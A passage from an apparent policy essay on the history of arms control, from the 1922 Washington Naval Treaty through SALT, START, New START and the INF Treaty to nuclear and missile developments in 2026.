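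A lack of money may limit the program before either rival does. In September 2026, Senate Majority Leader John Thune indicated that a special budget bill meant to provide much of the next year's funding was unlikely to pass. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty Amid Growth* reports Guetlein's warning that the effort would probably end if it did not get the extra money. *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that in November a Republican-led Senate committee cut the $17 billion request in its draft spending bill.

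## Limits instead of abolition for high-value weapons

Governments have capped some of the weapons they valued most, including battleships in 1922 and long-range nuclear missiles from 1972, but they never came close to giving these weapons up. Every cap also left something useful unrestricted. Governments may have exempted what they most wanted to keep, or they may have capped what they could count. The cases support both explanations to differing degrees.

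### Battleships and the Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning larger battleships, which navies then used as the measure of their strength. If all three built them, none would be ahead. Congress did not want to pay for the American program, and Britain was cutting its budget. Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, who led Japan's delegation to the naval talks that followed, thought his country would lose a building race against American industry.

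In February 1922 the three countries, with France and Italy, signed a treaty in Washington. The UK Foreign Office's *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1924) prints the text, which allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons each of capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. Japan could have 315,000 tons, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, and with a few exceptions no signatory could start building one for ten years. The United States scrapped or canceled 30 ships, Britain 23 and Japan 17.

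A ratio suits weapons that cancel each other out, because each navy keeps roughly its relative strength for less money. But the parties still had to agree on the ratio. Japanese planners thought they needed 70 percent of American strength to win a war, and the treaty allowed them 60. Katō accepted partly because the United States and Britain also promised not to build new bases or fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific. Without new bases there, a larger American fleet would have had trouble fighting near Japan.

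The treaty did not provide for inspectors. Each party told the others when it laid down a replacement ship and gave the ship's main dimensions. A battleship took years to build in a large shipyard, so building one in secret was hardly possible. In Coe and Vaynman's model, arms control is easiest when arming is slow and easy to detect. Italy did cheat on a smaller scale by building cruisers heavier than the treaty allowed.

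The treaty's main omission was a limit on total cruiser tonnage. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed the same ratios for cruisers, but Britain wanted 450,000 tons to protect its empire's sea routes and offered the Americans only 300,000. The negotiators gave up on a total limit and instead limited each ship to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. Navies then competed to build cruisers of exactly that size. Britain also asked to abolish submarines, which had done it great damage in the war, but France wanted 90,000 tons of them and the treaty set no limits on them.

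The treaty capped aircraft carriers, but very loosely. It allowed the United States 135,000 tons of them, when the country's only carrier was a converted coal ship of about 11,500 tons. It also let the United States turn two unfinished battlecruisers into carriers instead of scrapping them. Japan made similar conversions, and in 1941 it attacked Pearl Harbor with six carriers. Most admirals in 1922 still ranked the battleship first, so they had limited the weapon they prized most rather than deliberately keeping the best one for themselves.

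A further treaty, signed in London in 1930, capped the American, British and Japanese totals of cruisers, destroyers and submarines. This shows that the navies could have counted cruisers in 1922, and that they left cruisers out because they disagreed about how many each needed. The Japanese navy came to resent its smaller share, and the limits lasted about as long as Japan's leaders preferred that share to an arms race. Japan gave notice of withdrawal in December 1934, the Washington limits lapsed at the end of 1936, and in 1937 Japan began a battleship of nearly twice the permitted size.

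### The test ban and the missing inspections

By the early 1960s, nuclear tests in the atmosphere had spread radioactive fallout around the world, and the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were negotiating a ban on all tests. They could detect explosions in the air from outside each other's territory. Underground tests were harder to identify because instruments could not always distinguish them from earthquakes, so inspectors would have to visit the site.

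Early in 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was offering three such visits a year and Washington was asking for seven. Each number was a political judgment of how much doubt a government could live with, and neither came from a seismologist, as Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*. More visits would also have meant more chances to spy. The two sides disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language too, so agreeing on five visits would not have settled everything.

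The treaty they signed that August prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. It therefore needed no inspectors, and it ended most of the fallout, but it did little to slow the development of weapons. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff had made their support conditional on a vigorous underground program, which they got. Of the 1,030 tests the United States carried out before stopping in 1992, about 800 were underground, most of them after the treaty.

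Verification explains the gap better here than it does for cruisers, but military value also contributed. A government that wanted to keep testing had little reason to compromise between three inspection visits and seven, though it might have accepted more doubt about its rival's compliance if it had wanted to stop. A 1996 treaty would also ban underground tests, but it has never come into force.

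### SALT I and the warheads it did not count

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced the ABM Treaty and a five-year interim agreement on offensive missiles. The interim agreement, signed in May 1972, froze the number of launchers, meaning missile silos and submarine launch tubes. It allowed the United States 1,054 launchers on land and up to 710 on submarines, and the Soviet Union about 1,600 on land and up to 950 on submarines.

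American officials accepted the lower numbers partly because they were ahead in bombers and in a technology the agreement did not limit, multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs). These let one missile carry several warheads and aim each at a different target. The United States first tested MIRVs in 1968 and put them into service in 1970. The Soviet Union did not test any until 1973.

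MIRVs made a first strike more attractive. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be sure of destroying a silo. If every missile carries one warhead, an attacker who fires all 1,000 can destroy only 500 silos and has no missiles left, while the victim has 500. If every missile carries three warheads, the attacker can cover all 1,000 silos with 667 missiles and keep 333 in reserve. In practice, such an attack would have been extremely dangerous because submarines at sea could still have retaliated. But both countries would have been safer if neither had put MIRVs on its land-based missiles.

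In 1970 the United States proposed a ban on testing and deploying missiles with multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs), with on-site inspection. The Soviet Union would have had to stop before its first test, while the United States had already carried out many. The Soviet Union rejected inspection and proposed to ban production and deployment but not testing, which would have let it catch up. Each government proposed terms that suited its own position, much as each had done over the atomic bomb in 1946.

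The chance to verify a ban on MIRVs was also disappearing. Satellites and ships could observe flight tests, but once a country had perfected MIRVs, satellite images could not show how many warheads a missile carried. Launchers were easy to count from space, so a freeze on launchers could be verified without inspectors. The freeze also gave both sides a reason to put more warheads on each missile.

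In 1972 the United States had roughly 5,700 strategic (long-range) warheads and bombs and the Soviet Union about 2,500. By the end of the decade the American total had passed 9,000 and the Soviet total had more than doubled. In 1990 the two countries declared 10,563 and 10,271 under the next treaty's counting rules. The United States had expected to benefit from its lead, but Soviet missiles were larger and could carry more warheads, and by the late 1970s American officials worried that their silos were vulnerable. Kissinger, who had overseen the talks for Nixon, told reporters in December 1974 that he wished he had thought through the implications of "a MIRVed world" more carefully in 1969 and 1970.

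The ABM Treaty ruled out the large Soviet missile defense that MIRVs were meant to overwhelm, but the United States kept deploying MIRVs. They had become a cheap way to cover more targets, so by then verification can't have been the only obstacle to stopping deployment.

SALT II, signed in 1979, would have limited how many missiles could carry MIRVs, but the US Senate never ratified it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

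### START I and New START

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), which Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in July 1991, finally limited warheads. Each side could deploy up to 1,600 missiles and bombers with up to 6,000 warheads, and the treaty set an agreed number of warheads for each type of missile. The Soviet Union also had to halve its force of the heaviest missiles, which Americans feared most. The treaty allowed a dozen kinds of inspection, and Americans permanently monitored a Soviet missile factory from outside.

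The 2002 Moscow Treaty lowered deployed warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 a side but added no inspections of its own. In a 2021 paper for CSBA, a Washington think tank, former Pentagon official Eric Edelman credits the agreement with the largest numerical cuts of any nuclear arms treaty.

New START, signed in 2010, set the final ceilings. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, each country could deploy up to 1,550 warheads on up to 700 missiles and bombers, and could own no more than 800 launchers, including spares. The limit on spares was meant to stop either side from expanding quickly. Inspectors could make up to 18 visits a year. At a missile base, they received a list of how many warheads each missile carried, chose one missile, and counted the objects on it, which were covered to hide their design. This eased the transparency-security trade-off, because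 counting covered objects reveals much less than seeing the weapon itself.

Even these treaties left many weapons unlimited. New START counted each bomber as one warhead, although a B-52 can carry 20 nuclear cruise missiles. It did not limit warheads in storage or short-range weapons. *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the American stockpile held about 3,700 warheads in February 2026, of which only 1,770 were deployed. In March, the head of US Strategic Command said Russia had about 4,600 warheads, including 2,600 for strategic forces. That implies about 2,000 shorter-range weapons, which no treaty had ever capped, though *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) puts Russia's total closer to 4,400.

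| Agreement | What it capped | What it left free | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington treaty, 1922 | Tonnage of battleships and carriers | Numbers of cruisers, destroyers and submarines | Japan gave notice in 1934; lapsed at the end of 1936 |
| Test ban, 1963 | Tests in the air, in space and under water | Underground tests | Still in force |
| SALT I interim agreement, 1972 | Missile launchers | Warheads per missile; bombers | Expired in 1977, though both sides went on observing it |
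| START I, 1991 | 1,600 missiles and bombers; 6,000 warheads | Stored and short-range warheads; many bomber weapons | Expired in December 2009 |
| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | 1,700 to 2,200 deployed warheads | Stored and short-range warheads; launchers | New START replaced it in 2011 |
| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads; 700 deployed missiles and bombers | Stored and short-range warheads; most bomber weapons | Expired in February 2026 |

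The exemptions became less valuable over time. In 1972, SALT I left warheads uncapped, and they were the most important part of the competition. Under New START, the main exemption was a stored reserve, useful as insurance but needing weeks to years to load. So the idea that states always leave the most useful part uncapped fits SALT I well and New START rather poorly.

### Why nothing followed New START

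Inspections under New START paused during the pandemic, and Russia blocked them from resuming in 2022. In February 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty. It also stopped exchanging data, and the United States then did the same. Russia wanted the United States to end its support for Ukraine, and France and Britain to join future talks. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the main limits for one year after the treaty expired. Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but he did not accept the offer, and the treaty expired on February 5, 2026.

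Schneider (2026), in *No Extension of the New START Treaty?*, defends that decision, arguing that Russia had been violating the treaty for years and that Putin's offer included no verification. The Russian state outlet Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear* (2026) reports that Russia's envoy to the UN in Geneva blamed Washington, and points to American readiness to use its spare nuclear capacity. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. When the six months were up, the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that no dialogue was under way.

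China is the other obstacle. The American government wants a treaty that includes China, but the Chinese foreign ministry repeated on the day New START expired that China would not join disarmament talks for now. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) gives the obvious reason: China has a little over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000, counting retired ones. Equal ceilings at today's American level would not restrain China for years, and a separate ceiling at China's present level would lock in its inferiority. Japan accepted a lower ceiling in 1922, but it got the limits on Pacific bases in return. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that concessions on the more ambitious parts of Golden Dome might serve the same purpose, though it is not clear that Washington would offer them.

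Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) recounts that they announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set out no steps toward limits. Trump said that morning that the Chinese had asked whether the United States would cut 2,000 weapons if China stopped building, and he called the cut "a hard thing" for him to do. Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before it will negotiate, which may be a small opening. But Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the leaders gave no timetable.

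### What the three powers have done since

The United States and Russia could each expand their deployed forces quickly by loading stored warheads onto existing missiles and bombers. Each of the 400 American land-based missiles carries one warhead, but about half could carry three, which would raise the total to 800 warheads. The Federation of American Scientists thinks the submarines could realistically take another 400 to 500 over many months, and that crews could arm the bombers within days or weeks. Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines. A full expansion could nearly double both countries' deployed forces, though the organization considers that highly unlikely. The public has no official count of any warheads either country has added, because those numbers came from the treaty's declarations.

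Public plans give mixed signs of whether the United States will enlarge its strategic force. The US Air Force intends to dig 450 new silos for its next missile, but *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos* (Hadley, 2026) reports that they will replace the old ones one for one. Congress has provided $62 million toward reopening submarine launch tubes the Navy closed to comply with New START. The Pentagon is rewriting its guidance to give more weight to short-range weapons and possibly less to destroying enemy missiles before they launch. *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (Arms Control Association, 2026) notes that this could weaken the case for a larger strategic force, even as it makes Washington readier to threaten limited nuclear use. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, said in August that the United States and China both have nuclear weapons,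 so neither can "absolutely dominate".

Russia is still replacing its Soviet-era missiles, though its new heavy missile, the Sarmat, is more than eight years late and has failed more tests than it has passed. Russia has also deployed a new intermediate-range missile to Belarus, and *Russian Nuclear Weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that a nuclear storage site there appears to be nearly finished. China added about 20 warheads during 2025, and by January 2026 it had more launchers for intercontinental missiles than Russia or the United States. American officials also accuse China of resuming nuclear testing.

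### Did the limits do any good?

The United States and the Soviet Union had more than 60,000 warheads between them in the mid-1980s. In early 2026, the United States and Russia had about 10,500, including retired ones. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (2026) credits treaties with allowing these "enormous reductions". Treaties deserve only part of the credit, because none capped total stockpiles. Both countries withdrew thousands of short-range weapons in 1991 and 1992 through parallel announcements, and the Cold War was ending at the same time.

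The case for predictability is stronger. Both countries planned their new missiles and submarines assuming the other would stay within New START's limits. Without the treaty, each has to prepare for the warheads the other could add to its missiles. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the treaty for the United States, warned senators two days before it expired about having to deal with China's buildup and "a rapid Russian upload campaign" at once, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*.

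Skeptics think that supporters of arms control have cause and effect backward. The strategist Colin Gray argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that hostile states will not give up weapons they need against each other, while states on good terms have little need for a treaty. He quipped, "As peace breaks out, can arms control be far behind?" Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, extends the argument to a century of American practice. She contends that talks have never improved relations by themselves, that the United States keeps its agreements, and that its adversaries ignore theirs when inconvenient. Her examples include the growth of the Soviet arsenal after 1972, when many Americans had expected restraint.

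Much of the record fits Gray's argument. The Washington treaty failed as Japan turned toward war, and the deepest nuclear cuts came when Moscow and Washington were on their best terms. Edelman, who is skeptical of recent arms control, also thinks the agreements of the 1990s were relatively easy because the rivalry had faded.

But some agreements came at times of high tension. The test ban followed the Cuban missile crisis by ten months. Nixon signed SALT I in Moscow less than three weeks after ordering the mining of harbors in North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. Both agreements were modest and left each side free to improve its weapons, so hostility seems to limit how much rivals will give up more than whether they can agree. Gray's argument is also hard to test if signing a treaty counts as evidence that relations were good enough not to need one.

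Dodge's example of the Soviet buildup in the 1970s is weaker than it looks, because SALT I did not limit warheads and the United States had started adding them before the Soviet Union did. The buildup shows that a cap on launchers will not limit the number of warheads they carry.

New START's last three years are hard for the skeptics to explain. From 2023 Russia was fighting a country that the United States was arming, and it admitted no inspectors. The State Department still found no large-scale Russian activity above the limits, though it said Russia may have exceeded the 1,550-warhead ceiling by a small number during parts of 2024. Such a small excess changes very little, by Coe and Vaynman's reasoning about caps. Russia's industrial troubles may explain why it did not build many more missiles, but it already had spare warheads and could have loaded them onto existing missiles.

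## The INF Treaty, from elimination in 1987 to collapse in 2019

In December 1987 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. The treaty is the hardest nuclear case for the military-value claim because it made both countries destroy modern, working missiles, while the caps on longer-range missiles let them keep most of what they had.

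### What the missiles could do

The Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20 in 1976. *The INF Treaty of 1987* (Gassert, Geiger and Wentker, 2021), a collection of studies, gives the missile a range of about 5,000 kilometers and three warheads, each able to land within about 300 meters of a separate target. The missile was mobile, so it was harder to find and destroy than older missiles at fixed sites. Most SS-20s faced Western Europe, but 162 threatened China.

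The SS-20 could not reach the American mainland, except for Alaska. West European governments feared that Moscow could threaten them with a nuclear war that left the United States untouched, and that Washington might then stay out. In 1979 NATO made its "dual-track" decision to deploy new American missiles in Europe while offering to negotiate limits on such weapons.

NATO planned to deploy 464 American ground-launched cruise missiles in five countries and 108 American Pershing II ballistic missiles in West Germany. The cruise missiles, small pilotless jets that flew low to avoid radar, could travel about 2,500 kilometers but would need some three hours to do so. The Pershing IIs had a shorter range, about 1,800 kilometers, but were much faster. Moscow estimated their flight time at five to eight minutes, while NATO's experts estimated 15 to 20. As West German diplomats realized in 1983,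 the estimates differed largely because Soviet sensors needed about ten minutes to confirm a launch, which would have left Soviet leaders only the remaining minutes to react.

Soviet leaders feared that a Pershing II strike would kill them before they could order retaliation. Press leaks in 1980 had revealed an American directive that emphasized Soviet leaders and communications as targets. American specialists thought the missile lacked the range and accuracy for such a strike, but the Soviets did not believe them. Gorbachev called the missile "a gun pressed to our temple".

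### From the zero option to the signing

On November 18, 1981, Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which the United States would cancel its planned deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped missiles it had already fielded, the SS-20 and the older SS-4 and SS-5. Perkovich writes in *No Losers* that Assistant Defense Secretary Richard Perle pressed the idea on Reagan partly because Congress was more willing to fund new weapons if the government appeared to be seeking arms control. Reagan himself seems to have been sincere, since he wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. The American missiles began to arrive in late 1983, and the Soviet negotiators walked out.

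Gorbachev took power in 1985 and in January 1986 proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons in three stages. The plan came from the Soviet General Staff under Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev. *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2021) points out that the plan would have rid Europe of the Pershing II while preserving the Soviet advantage in conventional forces. When Reagan and Gorbachev met at Reykjavik that October, the Soviets stopped insisting that an agreement cover British and French missiles. But they would accept a deal on intermediate-range missiles only as part of a package with cuts in long-range weapons and limits on Reagan's missile defense program.

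In a memorandum on February 25, 1987, Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev urged him to negotiate on intermediate-range missiles separately from the rest of the Soviet arms control package. According to the National Security Archive (2019), which published the memorandum, Yakovlev based his case mainly on American politics. He argued that Reagan was weakened by the Iran–Contra scandal, over secret arms sales to Iran, and would leave office in two years, so Moscow needed a bold offer to get any agreement from him. The Politburo approved the change the next day.

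In April, Secretary of State George Shultz went to Moscow and pressed the Soviets to include shorter-range missiles in the treaty. He particularly wanted it to cover the SS-23, or Oka, a new mobile missile that they had tested to only 400 kilometers. Gorbachev agreed. He and his foreign minister had kept Akhromeyev out of that part of the meeting because the armed forces opposed the concession. Defense Minister Sergey Sokolov called the concession a "state crime". A few weeks later, a West German amateur pilot landed a light aircraft beside Red Square, and Gorbachev used the embarrassment to replace Sokolov. Soviet papers from October 1987 show that a modified Oka could fly up to 600 kilometers, so Shultz had better grounds for his demand than Soviet negotiators admitted.

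By July both sides had accepted a "double zero", which would eliminate intermediate-range and shorter-range missiles in Asia as well as Europe. West Germany removed another obstacle in August by promising to scrap its Pershing IA missiles. In September Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger asked to keep some intermediate-range missiles with non-nuclear warheads, but Reagan overruled him.

### Destruction and inspection

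By the end of May 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles, more than two-thirds of them Soviet.

| Range | Soviet missiles destroyed | American missiles destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 5,500 km | 889 (654 SS-20s, 149 SS-4s, 6 SS-5s and 80 cruise missiles not yet deployed) | 677 (234 Pershing IIs and 443 cruise missiles) |
| 500 to 1,000 km | 957 (718 SS-12s and 239 SS-23s) | 169 (Pershing IAs) |
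| Total | 1,846 | 846 |

The two governments began by giving each other lists of their missiles, launchers and sites. The Soviet Union listed 133 sites and the United States 34. Inspectors checked the lists in July and August 1988, then watched crews burn, crush, cut up or explode the missiles. Each country could also destroy up to 100 missiles by launching them unarmed. The two sides carried out more than 200 inspections in the first seven months.

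Short-notice visits were meant to deter anyone from hiding missiles. Each country could make 20 a year for three years, then 15 a year for five and 10 a year for another five, or 185 in all. Inspectors had to give 16 hours' notice of their arrival but named the site only after landing, and their hosts had to get them there within nine hours.

Verification was harder at a factory in Votkinsk, which still made the SS-25, a permitted intercontinental missile with a stage that looked like part of an SS-20. Up to 30 American inspectors therefore lived beside the plant and checked vehicles leaving it, using scales, measuring equipment and X-ray images. They could look inside missile canisters up to eight times a year. Soviet inspectors had the same rights at a plant in Utah. The Soviet Union also had to open the roofs of SS-25 shelters on request, up to six times a year, so that American satellites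 could see inside.

These rules were intrusive by earlier standards but still protected secrets. The hosts took all photographs at inspected bases, and inspectors could visit only declared or formerly declared sites. The Soviets had been willing to accept more intrusive inspections than the Americans, and the worry that transparency could harm security was no longer mainly Soviet. While planning the next treaty in early 1988, Shultz told colleagues that they would have to weigh the inspections they wanted against the effect on American security.

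### Doubt as an opening

Gassert and colleagues consider trust between Reagan and Gorbachev a key element in the treaty's success, but Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement* that doubt probably made the treaty possible.

On September 10, 1987, Reagan's advisers met him in a Miami hotel room to settle the remaining issues, beginning with verification. They disagreed about whether the new Soviet leaders intended to cooperate. Papers from late 1986 show Gorbachev's advisers in Moscow trying to work out what Iran–Contra and the Republican losses in that year's elections meant for American policy.

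Vaynman argues that a government sure its rival will cheat sees no point in a treaty, while one sure its rival will comply sees no need for inspectors. Political upheaval in the rival country can make a previously hostile government less sure that the rival will cheat. A deal then becomes worth trying, but only with strong inspections in case the rival does cheat.

Suppose a government gains 10 from a deal if its rival keeps it and loses 25 if the rival secretly breaks it. Inspections subtract 3, because they take money and expose secrets, but they catch cheating early enough to reduce the loss to 2. Having no deal is worth 0.

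| Chance that the rival will cheat | Value of a deal without inspections | Value of a deal with inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | −21.5 | −3.8 |
| 50% | −7.5 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 6.5 | 5.8 |

If the rival is 90 percent likely to cheat, the government is better off with no deal. At 50 percent, only an inspected deal is worth having, and at 10 percent, the drawbacks of inspections outweigh their benefits. An inspected deal can therefore be worthwhile even if the government has not come to see the rival as a friend.

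This explains the inspections better than trust does, since governments that fully trusted each other would have had little reason to post inspectors at each other's factory gates for 13 years. But the evidence is stronger for Washington than for Moscow. Vaynman acknowledges that precise accounts of Soviet thinking are scarce, and Yakovlev's memorandum is about how to get Reagan to sign, not whether the United States would comply. Vaynman's argument also allows military value to matter. If the loss from undetected cheating were 250 instead of 25, and inspections reduced it proportionally, to 20, the government would refuse the deal at 50 percent.

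### Were the missiles cheap to lose?

The treaty covered only about 3 or 4 percent of the world's nuclear weapons. It did not restrict missiles launched from aircraft or ships, and both countries had long-range missiles that could hit many of the same targets. They could also keep the warheads, and by 1990 the United States was reportedly converting its Pershing II warheads into bombs that might return to Europe. With so many other weapons available, a country that hid a few banned missiles would have gained little. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a small gain from cheating makes a deal easier to sustain.

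These substitutes did not fully replace the Pershing II, which combined speed and accuracy close to Soviet territory. A cruise missile launched from a ship is no faster than one launched from a truck, and aircraft have to get through air defenses. Moscow wanted the Pershing II gone for this reason, and the treaty removed that direct threat to the Soviet Union in exchange for Soviet missiles that mostly threatened America's allies. On that view, Gorbachev did well even though he gave up more missiles.

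Even before the treaty, Soviet planners appear to have doubted the value of nuclear war in Europe. Their conventional plans called for advances of 150 kilometers a day, but General Staff studies in 1968 and 1972 found that troops on a nuclear battlefield could not advance even 50, and that most would die of radiation. The planners could not say so openly because official doctrine required victory. Vitaly Kataev, a senior official in the party's defense industry department, later said that a few defense and industry chiefs had decided to deploy the SS-20 without expert advice, under pressure from the design bureaus and factories. These are recollections from after the Cold War, but they suggest that pressure from industry was as much a reason for the missile as military need.

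The Oka does not fit this account. It was a new missile that the Soviet armed forces prized, and they lost 239 of them because Gorbachev wanted an agreement. He thought the arms race was ruining the Soviet economy and hoped the treaty would quickly lead to deep cuts in long-range weapons. As with American missile defense in 1972, the government judged the weapon differently from its officers. The treaty is good evidence that political leaders can give up a useful weapon that their armed forces want to keep, although Gorbachev had to exclude his top military adviser from the room to do it.

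### How the missiles became valuable again

The right to inspect ended in May 2001, 13 years after the treaty took effect, but the ban had no end date. American intelligence officials later said that Russia probably began developing a forbidden cruise missile, the 9M729, in the mid-2000s. The treaty allowed tests of sea- and air-launched missiles from fixed launchers on land. According to the American account, Russia tested the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometers, then from a mobile launcher to less than 500. Either test might have looked legal by itself, but together they helped Russia develop a mobile ground-launched missile of forbidden range.

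The State Department first publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014 and repeated the charge every year through 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. Russia denied the charge and said the missile's range was 480 kilometers. It also accused the United States of violations, including placing missile defense launchers in Romania that Russia said could fire cruise missiles.

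Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, counts INF verification among the strongest nuclear verification systems and finds that these systems detected every known attempt at a serious violation. Intelligence agencies had to detect Russia's violation, the 9M729 missile, because inspections had ended years earlier. Russia kept the missile after being caught and had begun to deploy it by 2017.

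Russia had military reasons to want to escape the treaty's limits. President Vladimir Putin complained in 2007 that other countries in the region had missiles that only Russia and the United States were forbidden to own. The treaty's exemption for missiles on ships and aircraft also favored the United States, which had far more long-range cruise missiles at sea. Perkovich suggests that Russia may have cheated because it thought the military balance had turned against it, and that such cheating can point to a problem both sides need to fix. This helps explain why complaints about the violations had so little effect, though it does not excuse violating the treaty in secret.

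The large force of ground-launched missiles that China built after 1987 changed how the United States weighed the treaty. During the negotiations, some Soviet officers had worried about leaving East Asia out of the treaty, but most negotiators considered China a minor concern. Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, told Congress in 2017 that about 95 percent of China's missile force would violate the treaty if China belonged to it.

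Better guidance had meanwhile made missiles useful against air bases and ships even without nuclear warheads. American ships and aircraft could already carry such missiles in the Pacific, but ships hold a limited number and aircraft depend on bases that China can attack. Mobile land-based launchers are hard to find and add to the number of missiles ready to fire. The ships and aircraft that had made the ban easy to accept in 1987 were therefore less adequate substitutes for land-based missiles against China.

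President Donald Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the treaty. It suspended its obligations in February 2019 and withdrew on August 2. Defense Secretary Mark Esper blamed Russia for "producing and fielding" a banned weapon, as quoted by the Pentagon, now called the U.S. Department of War. The next day he said he wanted ground-launched missiles in Asia, preferably within months. The United States tested such a missile 16 days after the treaty ended, and it flew more than 500 kilometers.

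### Deployments since 2019

After the American withdrawal, Putin promised not to deploy intermediate-range missiles in any region unless the United States did so first. NATO dismissed this moratorium because Russia had already fielded the 9M729. On August 4, 2025, the Russian foreign ministry said that Russia no longer considered itself bound by the moratorium, citing American deployments. That October, Ukrainian officials said that Russia had fired the 9M729 at Ukraine 23 times since August and that one missile had flown more than 1,200 kilometers.

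Russia had used another intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, against a factory in the Ukrainian city of Dnipro in November 2024. Lewis (2025), in *Possible Oreshnik Deployment in Belarus*, says the missile probably consists of the first two stages of an intercontinental missile and can carry up to six nuclear warheads about 3,500 kilometers. The one that hit Dnipro carried 36 inert projectiles. Lewis and two colleagues used satellite images to identify a former airfield in eastern Belarus as a likely base. Murdoch (2026), in *Russia deploys missile brigade to Belarus as fears grow over new threat*, reports that Ukraine's intelligence chief said in September that units of the brigade equipped with the missile were in Belarus. In October the Russian state agency RIA Novosti reported a Belarusian statement that the Oreshnik there protects the western outpost of the Collective Security Treaty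 Organization, a Moscow-led military alliance.

The main American system is Typhon, a truck-borne launcher for Tomahawk cruise missiles, which have a range of over 1,600 kilometers. The Army sent one to the Philippines in April 2024 and left it there. *US to send more missile launchers to the Philippines despite China’s alarm* (Gomez, 2026) reported that more would follow. In May, American troops fired a Tomahawk from a Typhon during an exercise there (Chavez, 2026, *US Army fires Tomahawk missile from new Typhon launcher during Philippines drill*).

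The US Army first sent Typhon to Japan for an exercise in September 2025, and *China bristles at US Army's Typhon missile launcher in Japan* (Chavez, 2025) describes Beijing's objections. The launcher returned in 2026. *Okinawa Town Strongly Protests Deployment of US Typhon Missile Launcher* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that the United States will store it indefinitely at Kadena Air Base, within range of mainland China. The host town demanded that Washington cancel the plan. Russia had already sent Japan a protest note on September 3, and its foreign ministry called the launchers a threat to Russian security, according to *Russia protests U.S. Typhon deployment in Japan* (Xinhua, 2026).

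In 2024 the United States and Germany announced that American long-range missiles would begin arriving in Germany in 2026. But Höller (2026), in *German defense minister laments long-range strike ‘gap’ caused by planned US drawdown*, reported in May that neither of Germany's two options for getting Typhon missile launchers, hosting an American unit or buying them for its own forces, was working out.

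### Cheating, China and changed needs

Russian cheating gave the United States a legal reason to leave and persuaded its allies to support the decision, but it may not have been enough to cause the withdrawal. The Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk violated the ABM Treaty, yet Washington stayed in that treaty and Moscow eventually dismantled the radar. Washington also stayed in the INF Treaty for five years after publicly accusing Russia of violating it. In October 2018, Trump said the United States would develop the missiles the treaty banned unless both Russia and China agreed to stop, so Russian compliance alone might not have saved the treaty.

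The deployments since then suggest that American planners cared more about China than about Russia's 9M729 missile. The lasting deployments are in Asia, although Europe would have been the obvious place to start if the planners had mainly wanted to answer the 9M729. China cannot explain Russia's conduct in the same way. Russia has used its new missiles against Ukraine and stationed them in Belarus, although Putin's 2007 complaint suggests that he was also thinking of countries to the south and east.

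More accurate conventional weapons made these missiles more valuable to both countries, and would have done so even if Russia had complied. Harris's testimony and Putin's complaint both predate the treaty's end, so the evidence of rising value does not depend on the withdrawal. Still, this rise need not have ended the treaty. The two governments could have tried to amend it to allow conventional missiles, for example, although inspectors would then have had to distinguish them from nuclear ones.

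A new ban would have to include China, which has a large missile force and little reason to trade it for a few American launchers. In 1987 the United States had missiles in Germany that Soviet leaders feared enough to make concessions to have them removed. Perkovich suggests a broader trade with China, in which Washington would offer limits on missile defenses in return for limits on nuclear and conventional missiles with ranges above 500 kilometers.

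## Poison gas, landmines and cluster munitions

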